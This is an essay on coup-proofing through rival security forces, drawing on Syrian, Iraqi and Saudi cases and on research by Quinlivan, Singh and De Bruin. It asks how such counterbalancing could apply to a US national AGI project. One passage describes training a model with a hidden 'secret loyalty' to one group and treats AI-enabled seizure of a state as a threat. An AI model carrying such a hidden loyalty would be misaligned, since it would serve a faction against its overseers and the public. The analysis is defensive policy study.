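# Coup-proofing with rival security forces, and whether it would work for a national AGI project

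## Coups, coup-proofing and the idea of a national AGI project

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state to remove the government and take its place. Rulers who fear one often build a second armed force to counter their own army, and several security agencies to watch both. Political scientists call this counterbalancing, and have studied it almost entirely among soldiers, guards and secret police. It is now relevant to AI as well, because some American politicians and writers want the state to take over the companies that build the most capable AI systems. A government that owned such a system would have to decide who inside the state controls it, and how to stop those people from using it to take over the rest of the state.

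### Coups and self-coups

Much of the modern discussion starts from Edward Luttwak's *Coup D'Etat*, a practical handbook from the late 1960s. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) builds on Luttwak's definition, in which a coup begins with the "infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to remove the government's control of the rest. A coup therefore differs from a revolution, which comes from outside the state, and from an assassination, which removes a ruler without installing the killers. It needs very few people. The plotters move fast and succeed if the remaining officials and the public soon accept them as the new authorities.

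In a self-coup, the head of government seizes powers that the constitution denies to the office. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, did this in April 1992, when he dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution with the army's support. Coup-proofing offers little protection against self-coups, because rulers design it to protect themselves. A guard regiment that answers only to the president can stop a mutinous general, but it can also surround the parliament on the president's orders.

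### The guardianship dilemma

In a 1996 essay on civil-military relations, the political scientist Peter Feaver argued that a state needs armed forces strong enough to do anything the civilian government asks, but obedient enough to do only what it authorises. Scholars call the conflict between these two requirements the guardianship dilemma. An army that can defeat a foreign invader can usually overthrow its own government too, and a ruler who weakens the army to feel safer at home becomes more vulnerable to attack from abroad.

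Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argued in 2015, using a formal model, that the usual statement of the dilemma is too simple. Officers who overthrow a ruler must then defeat the foreign enemy as well, so a grave external threat gives them a reason to stay loyal. In this model, the danger is that officers may privately think the threat is milder than the ruler does, which leads the ruler to overestimate their loyalty. This makes the dilemma less severe but doesn't remove it, because a ruler can't be sure what the officers believe.

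Established democracies guard against coups mostly through law, legislatures and professional norms. In the United States the president commands the army, but only Congress can declare war, and the Constitution forbids it to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Officers swear their oath to the Constitution, not to the president. Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that a professional officer corps with its own sphere of expertise will tend to stay out of politics. These safeguards all depend on people following rules they could break. Counterbalancing depends on this less, because a general who ignores the law still has to get past another armed force with a different commander.

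### Quinlivan's five elements

Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defined coup-proofing as the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup. He had a striking record to explain. Plotters attempted fifty-five coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of them succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, three of them in 1949. Then Hafez al-Asad took power in Syria in November 1970, Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979, and both men still ruled when Quinlivan wrote twenty years later. (Asad died in office in 2000. It took a foreign invasion to remove Saddam Hussein in 2003.)

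Comparing those two regimes with the Saudi monarchy, Quinlivan found that all three shared five elements:

1. The ruler gives the posts that matter most in a coup to people tied to the regime by family, ethnicity or religion, and applies looser standards of loyalty elsewhere.
2. The regime creates an armed force parallel to the regular military.
3. Several internal security agencies with overlapping jurisdictions watch the military and one another, each with its own line of communication to the leadership.
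4. The regime encourages technical expertise in the regular military.
5. The regime finds the money for all of this.

Later writers call the use of the parallel force and the overlapping agencies counterbalancing, and this is the part of coup-proofing discussed here. A counterweight force is any armed body outside the regular military command that can resist a coup, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police.

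Quinlivan argues that a ruler cannot staff the whole army with loyal people because there are too few of them. The Alawites, the religious minority to which Asad belonged, made up about 120 in every 1,000 Syrians. Men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4 per cent of the population, so if every Alawite man of that age joined the security forces, they would supply 13.7 men per 1,000 Syrians. American police forces have slightly more than 2 officers per 1,000 people, while Northern Ireland needed as many as 20 during its conflict. A committed minority can therefore just about police a country, but it cannot also fill a large field army. One division needs roughly 10,000 men in its lower ranks, which takes a community of more than 70,000 people even if every man of the right age serves, and Saddam Hussein's own tribe was only about 0.1 per cent of Iraq's population. The ruler has to recruit the main army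 from people he does not trust, so he keeps a smaller, trusted force beside it.

Three surviving regimes are weak evidence that these methods work. Quinlivan did not compare them with regimes that used the same methods and fell. He also lists other reasons why coups had become less common in the leading Arab states by 1980, including military governments' failure to solve their countries' problems and officers' loss of prestige through defeat. Later studies of many more countries do find that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed.

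### What there is to control in an AGI project

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. In a national AGI project, a state owns, directs or controls the effort to build and run such a system. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize a state. If they are right, the guardianship dilemma also applies to a national AGI project. But such a project is not much like an army, and it has several parts that need guarding.

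The weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Unlike a tank division, weights can be copied, so a thief can take them while leaving the original in place and perhaps no sign of the theft. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, considers it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, and that it therefore has fuller access to their best models than the American government does.

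Compute, the computing power used to train and run models, is far easier to guard. It sits in large buildings full of specialised chips, and soldiers can surround a building or cut its electricity. Governments already treat compute as a strategic supply. For example, Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes a "compute roadmap", co-led by the president's chief science adviser, that should give national security agencies enough computing power to run advanced AI.

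Whoever controls the training process controls how the system behaves, and could give it a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. This danger has no close military parallel, because training would put the loyalty into every copy of the model at once, while a plotter in an army has to win over officers one at a time, and any of them may reveal the plot.

Somebody must also decide when a finished model may be used, and by whom. American companies now decide this themselves. SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 asks leading developers to let the government examine their most advanced systems up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Developers may decline the request. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, runs the classified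 tests that determine which models qualify.

The state already gives orders on the military use of AI. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told the Secretary of War to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, so that the forces adopt AI systems "that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This is a sensible rule against AI systems that ignore their commanders, but it gives no protection against an unlawful order from the top of that chain.

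A state could apply counterbalancing to such a project in several ways. It could run duplicate projects, giving each agency its own complete AI system, staff and compute. It could divide functions so that no agency can do much alone, for instance by having one hold the weights and another the data centres. Or it could require joint approval, so that an action needs the consent of several independent officials or bodies.

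### The United States in December 2026

The United States has no national AGI project. Private companies build its most capable models, and the federal government's arrangements with them rest largely on promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

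Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal civil service. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes that Trump had earlier promised a body modelled on the Space Force, an armed service. The Super Intelligence Force is instead a task force that must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and the proper role of the federal government.

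The task force's 120-day period began on 15 October, when it adopted its charter, and ends on 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. Clayton and the National Cyber Director took charge of a working group on the accord, and Michael took charge of a system through which companies will report breaches and other failures. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that industry will remain mainly responsible for managing risk, and that a government agency may later take over the task force's functions.

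The force is not an example of counterbalancing, although four agencies lead it, because its leaders are meant to coordinate the government's approach, all of them answer to the same two people, and none of them gains possession of a frontier model through it. The Justice Department has since added its own Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as a body for coordinating law enforcement and as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. There is no evident rivalry between the two.

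On 3 December members of the Super Intelligence Force met the accord's signatories and set deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards in place, and an independent committee of its board should meet to review compliance.

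Some of the companies want more than this. On 30 November Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed giving government the authority to block the training or release of a model, according to the Axios report in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, answered that such rules amount to "regulatory capture", since large firms can afford them and start-ups cannot. Amodei's proposal would give the state a veto over deployment but leave the weights with the companies. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill can pass soon. The Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November's elections, but a president who opposes binding rules can veto the bill, and overriding the veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

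### The argument over nationalisation

Others want public ownership as well as regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies, and the journalist Spencer Ackerman wants it to own all of them. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few very rich men, and his *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) says the owners should be paid nothing. He sees the issue as whether the public or a handful of owners should be sovereign. As evidence that the companies cannot set their own limits, he cites a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model's release only above a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars of damage. He would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry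 for national defence. The Act seems a weak basis for confiscation, because the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and no statute can waive that requirement.

Adam Thierer makes the opposing case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as the equity stakes that administration officials have reportedly discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that markets reveal which ideas work by letting firms try them and fail, and that officials who co-owned the firms would replace this trial and error with political judgement about which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He thinks broad taxes and generally applicable regulation can deal with the real concerns,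 and that state control would endanger freedom of speech, among other things.

Neither Ackerman nor Thierer says much about who inside the government would control the system after the government took it over. Ackerman writes of the people winning, but a president who used the Defense Production Act would put the companies under the executive branch, which already commands the army and the intelligence agencies. Thierer's point about competition is also relevant to preventing coups, though he does not make that connection. Several rival firms now hold separate frontier models, so capturing one firm would not give anyone control of them all. Merging them into a single national project would end that dispersal, and splitting the project among agencies would be an attempt to restore some of it within the state.

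## How rival security forces stop a coup

A small group of plotters needs the rest of the army to accept the coup's result, so a rival security force much smaller than the army can defeat them if it changes what other officers expect to happen.

### How a small group takes a state

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on a study of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said they backed the side that seemed likelier to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers, and that their politics had little to do with it. Singh rejects the view that a coup is a violent election, in which each officer backs the side he agrees with. He also rejects Luttwak's view that a coup is a kind of battle, which the more competent side wins. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret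 Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), Singh argues that both sides want to rule the country without ruining it, so they hesitate to use heavy force and usually surrender or flee once they start losing.

Singh instead models a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, notes that he uses a version called the battle of the sexes. In the textbook story, a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go, and each would rather give way than go out alone. Officers may likewise prefer the president or the plotters, but most would rather join their colleagues' side than fight them. Either side can therefore win, depending on which one officers expect their colleagues to join.

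The plotters begin with a core of officers who command troops within reach of the capital. These troops seize the main broadcasting stations and sites such as the parliament, the airport and the bridges. Some of these have little tactical value, but Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that the parliament building matters as a symbol, much like the flag flying over it. The plotters also try to capture the leader. Matthews (2025) found in *If You’ll Be My Bodyguard* that coups between 1950 and 2017 were more likely to succeed when the plotters did so.

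Then the plotters go on air and announce that they have already won. This is usually untrue at the time, but commanders who believe it support the plotters, which makes it true. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook's review of his book. A national broadcast works better than a rumour because it creates common knowledge, an idea Singh takes from Michael Chwe, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. An officer who hears on the radio that the capital has fallen knows that other commanders have heard it too, whereas a private report wouldn't tell him what they believe.

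Senior generals succeed at coups more often than junior officers do, and Singh attributes this to their greater influence over what the rest of the army hears and believes. He counts a coup as successful if it displaces the government for at least a week and the new government is substantively different (definition quoted in Anderson 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*).

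Governments can also try to convince soldiers that a coup will fail. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh credits the broadcast with defeating it. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian leader who opposed them. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were decrepit and that their troops were deserting them. The plotters called off their attack on the parliament because they doubted that the soldiers would obey. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement, while President Erdoğan spoke to the nation through an aide's phone on a channel the soldiers hadn't yet shut down. Singh argues that a general who shows his own face is more convincing than an anonymous statement, because people assume he would take that risk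 only if he expected to win.

Orbach thinks Singh gives too little weight to ideology. When junior officers occupied central Tokyo in February 1936, some senior generals favoured them, and wavering officers had begun to think they would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, and nobody influential could keep supporting it. Orbach also objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. I think the Tokyo example amends the coordination account rather than refuting it, since an officer's estimate of who will win depends partly on whom he thinks the soldiers will obey.

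Rabinowitz raises a case that is harder to explain with the theory, the 1967 coup attempt in Ghana. The plotters gained control of the messaging and senior officers hesitated to oppose them, as the theory predicts, but mid-level officers loyal to the government then confronted the plotters and arrested them. A ruler who builds a counterweight force is trying to keep such officers close to his palace.

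### Two ways to interfere with a coup

A counterweight force makes plotting harder because the plotters must recruit it, bring enough troops to beat it, or hope it joins them once the coup is announced. Recruiting it is hard to hide because the leaders of rival forces rarely meet, whereas officers in a single army meet all the time without arousing suspicion, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* explains. Bringing more troops means approaching more commanders, any of whom may talk. If each approach carried a 5 per cent risk of exposure, a plot that needed five approaches would have a 77 per cent chance of staying secret, and one that needed twenty would have a 36 per cent chance.

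This helps explain why a regime that fears its officers would still train them well, the fourth of Quinlivan's elements. A skilled officer plans for the worst case, in which the guard fights, so he wants several times the guard's strength before he will move. He also wants detailed plans, which require more messages that the security services can intercept. Quinlivan argues that such officers are less likely to attempt a coup and easier to catch if they do. He bases this on reasoning about how professionals behave and doesn't cite a plot that officers abandoned for these reasons.

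Soldiers in a counterweight force can also have their own reason to resist a coup. If it succeeds, the new rulers are likely to disband the force or reduce its status, because the old ruler might use it to lead a rebellion against them. The soldiers can foresee this. The plotters may promise to leave the force alone, but nothing obliges them to keep the promise after they have won. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The political scientist Erica De Bruin (2018) finds in *Preventing Coups d’état* that counterbalancing works more through this willingness to resist than by making plots harder to coordinate.

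According to a review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), De Bruin's later book would have benefited from setting out the costs, benefits and probabilities formally. A small example with invented numbers shows how they fit together. Suppose a commander must either join a coup or resist it, and values the possible outcomes as follows.

| Choice | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
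| Ordinary commander joins | +10 | −100 |
| Guard commander joins | −15 | −100 |
| Either commander resists | −20 | +5 |

Let *p* be the commander's estimate of the probability that the coup will succeed. An ordinary commander expects 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) from joining and −20*p* + 5(1 − *p*) from resisting. Joining is better when 110*p* − 100 > 5 − 25*p*, so *p* must exceed 105/135, or about 78 per cent. This threshold is already high because the penalty for joining a failed coup is so heavy, which explains why plotters try so hard to look as if they have won.

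The guard commander differs only in that he loses his unit and its privileges if the coup succeeds, even if he helped, so the +10 becomes −15. Joining is now better only when 85*p* − 100 is greater than 5 − 25*p*, which raises the threshold to 105/110, or about 95 per cent. This works even if he isn't fond of the ruler. He would still join a coup almost certain to succeed, because he does slightly better by helping the winners than by fighting them. If the winners would treat him equally badly whether or not he helped, the threshold would be 100 per cent and no broadcast could win him over.

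A believable promise to spare the guard unit weakens the effect. If the guard commander thinks there is an even chance that the plotters will keep it, joining a successful coup is worth −2.5 to him on average, and his threshold falls to about 86 per cent. Plotters therefore have a strong incentive to make such promises, so guards have good reason to doubt them.

The guard's likely resistance also affects whether officers outside it join a coup. Suppose an ordinary commander thinks the coup has a 90 per cent chance of success if the guard stays in its barracks and a 40 per cent chance if it fights. If he needs an overall chance of at least 78 per cent to join, he will do so only if he puts the chance of the guard fighting below about one in four. The guard can therefore stop the coup if officers think it likely enough to fight, even if it could never defeat the whole army.

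Real commanders can also wait before choosing a side. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) models coups as a coordination problem among elites and argues that waiting is dangerous because the winners purge the losers. Undecided officers therefore try to act first, which could help either side. If the guard resists openly in the first few hours, these officers have a reason to rush to join the government rather than the plotters.

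### What a counterweight force needs

In a 2020 interview with Hamilton College, De Bruin called it crucial that the force report to the regime independently of the military chain of command. It may answer to an interior ministry or directly to the ruler. If the force took orders from the army's chief of staff, a chief of staff plotting a coup could order it to stay in its barracks.

Quinlivan argues that the rival force should also have the same kinds of equipment as the regular army, because army officers otherwise won't take it into account. It must be able to fight whatever disloyal troops reach the regime's critical points, though it need not be able to win a civil war, and its members must believe they can face the army. Rulers build such forces almost entirely from ground troops, because the task is to keep other troops away from the palace. They restrain their air forces by other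 means. The Saudis, for example, have often restricted fuel for training flights, which limits how far pilots can fly.

A rival force's size can't make up for a lack of weapons and training. Iraq's Popular Army, the ruling Baath Party's militia, may have had as many as 650,000 members at one point during the 1980–88 war with Iran, but it had few supporting weapons and little training, and it often collapsed when the Iranians attacked. In Capozza's model, an actor's weight in a coup comes from arms, command and proximity, and extra members add nothing.

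The force must also be close to the seat of government. A coup may be over in hours, so a loyal division on a distant frontier could arrive too late to stop it. Matthews finds that plotters are less likely to capture a leader who has a presidential guard. On Singh's account, avoiding capture matters for more than the leader's safety, because a leader who is still free can go on air and contradict the plotters.

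Finally, the ruler needs to hear about a plot from somebody outside the plotters' hierarchy. Hafez al-Asad ran his government in Syria mostly by telephoning people, but one biographer thought that the only people allowed to call him were perhaps three or four security chiefs. These chiefs could reach him without going through the army or the defence ministry.

### Family, sect and tribe

A well-armed guard beside the palace with its own chain of command is also well placed to carry out a coup. Rulers try to prevent this by choosing its members from groups they trust. Ibn Saud, the founder of Saudi Arabia, married into the families of allies and defeated opponents, which also helped him keep watch on them. Saddam Hussein married two of his daughters to important officials. In 1976 the Iraqi leadership, embarrassed by how many of its members came from the town of Tikrit, banned public figures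 from using names that showed their tribe or birthplace. The ruling party's files still recorded each member's tribe, and Saddam used them to decide whom to promote.

These ties also change what a soldier stands to lose. The history of the Syrian officer corps gave Asad's fellow Alawites good reason to fear a change of regime. Kurdish officers lost their place after a coup in 1954, and Sunni officers were purged after another in 1963. Druze officers lost their place when a coup attempt failed after 1966, and the Isma'ilis, another religious minority, were out of power by the end of the decade. An Alawite soldier who expected his own community to be next had much the same reason to resist a coup as the guard commander in the example.

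But loyalty to a shared sect does more to keep the sect in power than to protect any one ruler. Asad took power in 1970 by forcing out Salah al-Jadid, a fellow Alawite who had been his partner in the 1966 coup. Family ties can fail too, as they did when Saddam's sons-in-law defected.

Rulers never have enough trusted people to fill an army, as Quinlivan showed with his arithmetic about the Alawites. The Saudi royal family, for example, is only about 0.2 per cent of the Saudi population. But Quinlivan argues that a ruler with a reliable guard can keep a much larger army than he could raise from people he trusts, because the guard can counter it.

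### The Saudi and Iraqi guards

The Saudi National Guard is older than the regular army and descends from the Bedouin forces with which Ibn Saud conquered the country. It still recruits from the tribes that stayed loyal to him when the Ikhwan, religious warriors from his own army, revolted in 1929, whereas the regular army draws heavily on the Hejaz, a region he conquered. In the 1970s Saudi planners stationed the army in new military cities near the borders and placed the Guard's main garrisons between the army and the capital, so mutinous army units would have had to get past the Guard to reach Riyadh. They sent another Guard force to protect the oil installations in the east.

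By the late 1990s the Guard had eight brigades and the regular army had nine, though the army's were more heavily equipped. Much of the royal subsidy that supports the tribes' traditional Bedouin life also passes through the Guard, so a coup against the royal family would threaten the income of guardsmen and their relatives.

Iraq's Republican Guard was a small force in Baghdad before the Baath Party took power in 1968. Saddam Hussein restaffed it with party members and, increasingly, with men from Tikrit. When the war with Iran began in 1980, it was still an enlarged brigade, and he held it back from the initial invasion. He sent it to the front only after the attack on the city of Khorramshahr stalled, and even then part of it returned to Baghdad to protect the regime.

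The Guard had about seven brigades by 1986. In March 1987 the leadership concluded that its defensive strategy might lose the war and decided to expand the Guard into an attacking force, which eventually had twenty-eight brigades. Tikrit could not supply so many men, so the regime transferred capable soldiers from the army, drafted students and recruited from a wider range of communities. The Guard became better at fighting Iran but was no longer a small body of trusted men. After the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, Saddam formed a Special Republican Guard from soldiers selected for reliability. Part of its job was to protect him from the ordinary Republican Guard, which now posed the same guardianship dilemma it was supposed to solve.

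### Agencies that watch the army and one another

Rulers need to discover plots as well as resist them, but a single security service can itself become a threat. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the Baath Party's security chief, attempted a coup in Iraq. He had little political support and organised the coup badly, but he almost succeeded because there was no other security chief to stop him. The regime then created more security agencies. By the late 1990s its independent Military Security Service had 5,000 members, enough to place agents at every level of the armed forces.

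Quinlivan compares the arrangement to a market with several sellers of security and one buyer. He notes that a regime may fall if its secret police do nothing, though it can survive an inactive army. Competition gives each agency a reason to stay active, since a chief who misses a plot that his rival reports will look incompetent or disloyal. The agencies' duties overlap deliberately. Syria's General Intelligence Directorate, Military Intelligence and Air Force Intelligence could each work both at home and abroad, so none had sole charge of any subject.

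The agencies' crimes also tie them to the regime. In 1991 a journalist reported that Kurdish rebels had captured an Iraqi prison defended by 300 secret policemen and guards, none of whom survived. Men who expect to be killed whichever side they choose gain nothing by changing sides. But those rebels were the agencies' victims, whereas generals who seized power in Baghdad might have wanted to keep an experienced secret police. The fear of revenge therefore probably protected Saddam less against a coup than against an uprising.

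### The Syrian standoff of 1984

Syria had several counterweight forces, each tied to a powerful individual. The first was the Defence Companies, which Asad created to protect airfields and government buildings around Damascus and placed under his brother Rifaat. By 1982 they had grown to four brigades and had priority for the newest tanks and anti-aircraft missiles. Asad could also call on the Special Forces, the Republican Guard and the 3rd Armoured Division, a regular army unit that he kept near the capital under a commander with personal ties to him.

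In late 1983 Asad fell seriously ill and came to suspect that his brother Rifaat, who commanded the largest force in Damascus, meant to succeed him. Asad reportedly ordered the Special Forces and parts of the 3rd Armoured Division into the city to reinforce the Republican Guard, and on the night of 26 February 1984 the Special Forces and the Republican Guard deployed there. On 30 March Rifaat sent his own troops into Damascus in force. During the standoff, the sheikhs of the Murshidiyya, an Alawite group, reportedly told their followers to leave Rifaat's Defence Companies. The standoff ended when the brothers met and Rifaat accepted Asad's authority.

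Asad had trusted Rifaat with the Defence Companies because they were brothers, but the Companies became the main threat to Asad's rule. If they had been the only counterweight force in Damascus, Rifaat might have taken power before anyone could organise against him. But he faced other armed units for more than a month. During that time he could not plausibly claim to have won, and some of his soldiers' leaders turned against him.

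In late May Asad put Rifaat and a planeload of other senior officers on a flight to Moscow and told them to wait there for instructions. He later called the others home, while Rifaat went into exile in Geneva. Asad reduced the core of the Defence Companies to an ordinary army division on ordinary pay. Other soldiers, probably the Alawites he considered reliable, moved to the Special Forces and the Republican Guard.

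## Does counterbalancing prevent coups?

A presidential guard might deter officers from attempting a coup, defeat them if they try, or fight them to a standstill and start a civil war. The best evidence is that counterbalancing does not make coup attempts less frequent, but does make them more likely to fail and more likely to turn into civil wars.

A ruler's chance of losing office to a coup in a given year is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a working paper, counts 245 successes in 491 attempts, or about half. Suppose, with invented figures for everything except that success rate, that a ruler faces a 5 per cent chance of an attempt each year, and so a 2.5 per cent chance of losing office to one. If a new guard cuts the success rate to 30 per cent, his risk falls to 1.5 per cent. But if the guard also angers the army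 so much that the chance of an attempt rises above 8.3 per cent, his risk is higher than it was without the guard.

### De Bruin's evidence on success

Counterbalancing is hard to measure. Belkin and Schofer (2003), in *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, used the yearbooks of the International Institute for Strategic Studies to count each country's military and paramilitary organisations, and to compare the size of the paramilitaries with that of the armed forces as a whole. This measure is crude because it treats a border force on a distant frontier the same as a regiment beside the palace, though only the regiment could reach the ruler in time to stop a coup.

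De Bruin set out to record who supervises each security force, how it recruits, what weapons it has and where it is stationed, to identify forces that could act as counterweights. She began with 65 countries and more than 1,200 sources. By the time of her 2020 book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, she had used more than 2,200 sources, including government documents, press reports and memoirs by coup participants (De Bruin, 2021, *6+1 Questions*). *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) presents the finished dataset, which covers 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010.

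De Bruin's main result, first published in 2018, is that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. This doesn't seem to be because such rulers have weak armies, which would be bad at coups anyway. De Bruin checked, and The Strategy Bridge's review reports that military strength correlated only weakly with both coup success and counterbalancing. Matthews's finding that plotters are less likely to capture a leader who has a guard gives the result some independent support.

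Statistics of this kind can't show why coup attempts failed, so De Bruin also examined sixteen attempts in detail, twelve that failed and four that succeeded. These cases are the basis for her view that counterweight forces work mainly by resisting coups, and much less by making plots harder to organise. Her book gives particular attention to Kenya under Daniel arap Moi, Morocco under Hassan II and Panama under Manuel Noriega. In Kenya in August 1982, air force men seized the radio station in Nairobi and announced that Moi had fallen, but army units and a paramilitary police force, the General Service Unit, put down the revolt. In Panama in October 1989, officers captured Noriega in his headquarters, but the coup failed because loyal units came from outside the capital and freed him.

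Sixteen attempts are enough to show that the resistance was real, but they are a poor test of the other explanation, that rival forces make plots harder to organise. If plotters give up for that reason, there is no coup attempt to study, and the plot may never become known. The better test is whether countries with rival forces have fewer attempts, and De Bruin found that they don't.

De Bruin limits her claims to traditional military coups in countries where the norm against coups is weaker than in the United States, and her book doesn't cover self-coups or insurrections. It came out as Americans were asking whether Donald Trump's efforts to stay in office amounted to a coup, and De Bruin has since written that she would be more explicit about how her research does and doesn't apply to such events. An American government can't use her figures to estimate how often a rival agency would stop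 its own president.

### New forces and new attempts

De Bruin found that governments with counterweight forces faced as many coup attempts as governments without them. When a government created a new force, the odds of an attempt rose in the following year. De Bruin thinks these drawbacks help explain why more rulers don't use counterbalancing.

Her explanation is that army officers resent a new guard, because it takes money, recruits and prestige from the army and shows that the ruler doesn't trust them. They also have a reason to stage a coup soon, because the guard will be easier to beat before it has finished training. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana built up a presidential guard and removed it from the army's command. Soldiers and police overthrew him in February 1966, and officers afterwards listed the guard's privileges among their grievances.

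But the same pattern would appear if rulers create new forces when they hear rumours of a coup, and the rumours are correct. De Bruin thinks the new forces do cause coup attempts, but according to The Strategy Bridge, she acknowledges that she has no empirical evidence favouring this explanation over the alternative.

To see why some rulers survive after creating new security forces, De Bruin compared Ghana with three other countries whose leaders had created them. Modibo Keita of Mali formed a popular militia, and the army removed him in 1968. Fidel Castro in Cuba and Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone created paramilitary police forces and survived. De Bruin then divided her full dataset by type of force. New militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police forces had no statistically significant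 relationship with that risk.

The result for police fits the four cases, but the result for presidential guards fits badly with Ghana, where the guard was probably a cause of the coup. Guards may provoke armies only in some circumstances, or the data may have included too few new guards to reveal an effect. "No statistically significant relationship" means that the data could not rule out chance, so a ruler shouldn't assume that the army won't object to a new guard. A plausible advantage of police is that every state needs them, so soldiers may not see a better-armed police force as a replacement for themselves.

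### From coup attempt to civil war

Coups rarely turn into civil wars, partly because the losing side usually gives up early, as Singh argues. A counterweight force makes a coup more likely to become one, because its members have more to lose and so have a reason to keep fighting after an ordinary army unit would have surrendered.

De Bruin found that armed counterweights increase the risk that a coup attempt will escalate. For example, she compares two coups in the Dominican Republic. In 1963 the army removed President Juan Bosch without bloodshed. In 1965 an attempt to bring him back split the armed forces, and the two sides fought over the capital until the United States sent in troops. The resistance that makes coups fail in her data is therefore also dangerous, because a guard willing to fight for the ruler may have to do so in the middle of a city.

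Rulers can also trade the risk of a coup for the risk of a rebellion far from the capital. In *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, Powell (2017) studied authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011. In regimes with extensive coup-proofing, civil war became considerably more likely when the risk of a coup was high, but coup-proofing made no difference when that risk was low. His explanation is that a ruler can use a good guard to crush a rebellion, but won't send it away from the palace while he fears a coup. In August 2014, for example, as the Islamic State was taking Iraqi territory, Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki placed his special operations forces around Baghdad to protect his position.

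This can be a rational choice for the ruler, even if it is bad for the country. Powell cites a dataset of more than 500 leaders who lost office by irregular means, in which coups removed more leaders than all other causes combined and over five times as many as rebellions. He also cites Philip Roessler's finding that when rulers purge an ethnic group from government, the group becomes less likely to attempt a coup and more likely to start an insurgency.

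The rebels in Powell's civil wars may have had nothing to do with a coup, whereas De Bruin examines whether a coup attempt itself grows into a civil war. A ruler who builds a strong guard and keeps it at home may be exposed to both kinds of war.

### Rulers who fear coups build guards

By the count Belkin and Schofer used in 2003, France had its last successful coup in 1958 and Syria in 1970. The conditions for a coup had disappeared in France, whereas Syria avoided one because the Asad family worked hard to prevent it. Syria was therefore less safe than France, even though neither country had had a successful coup in the previous thirty years.

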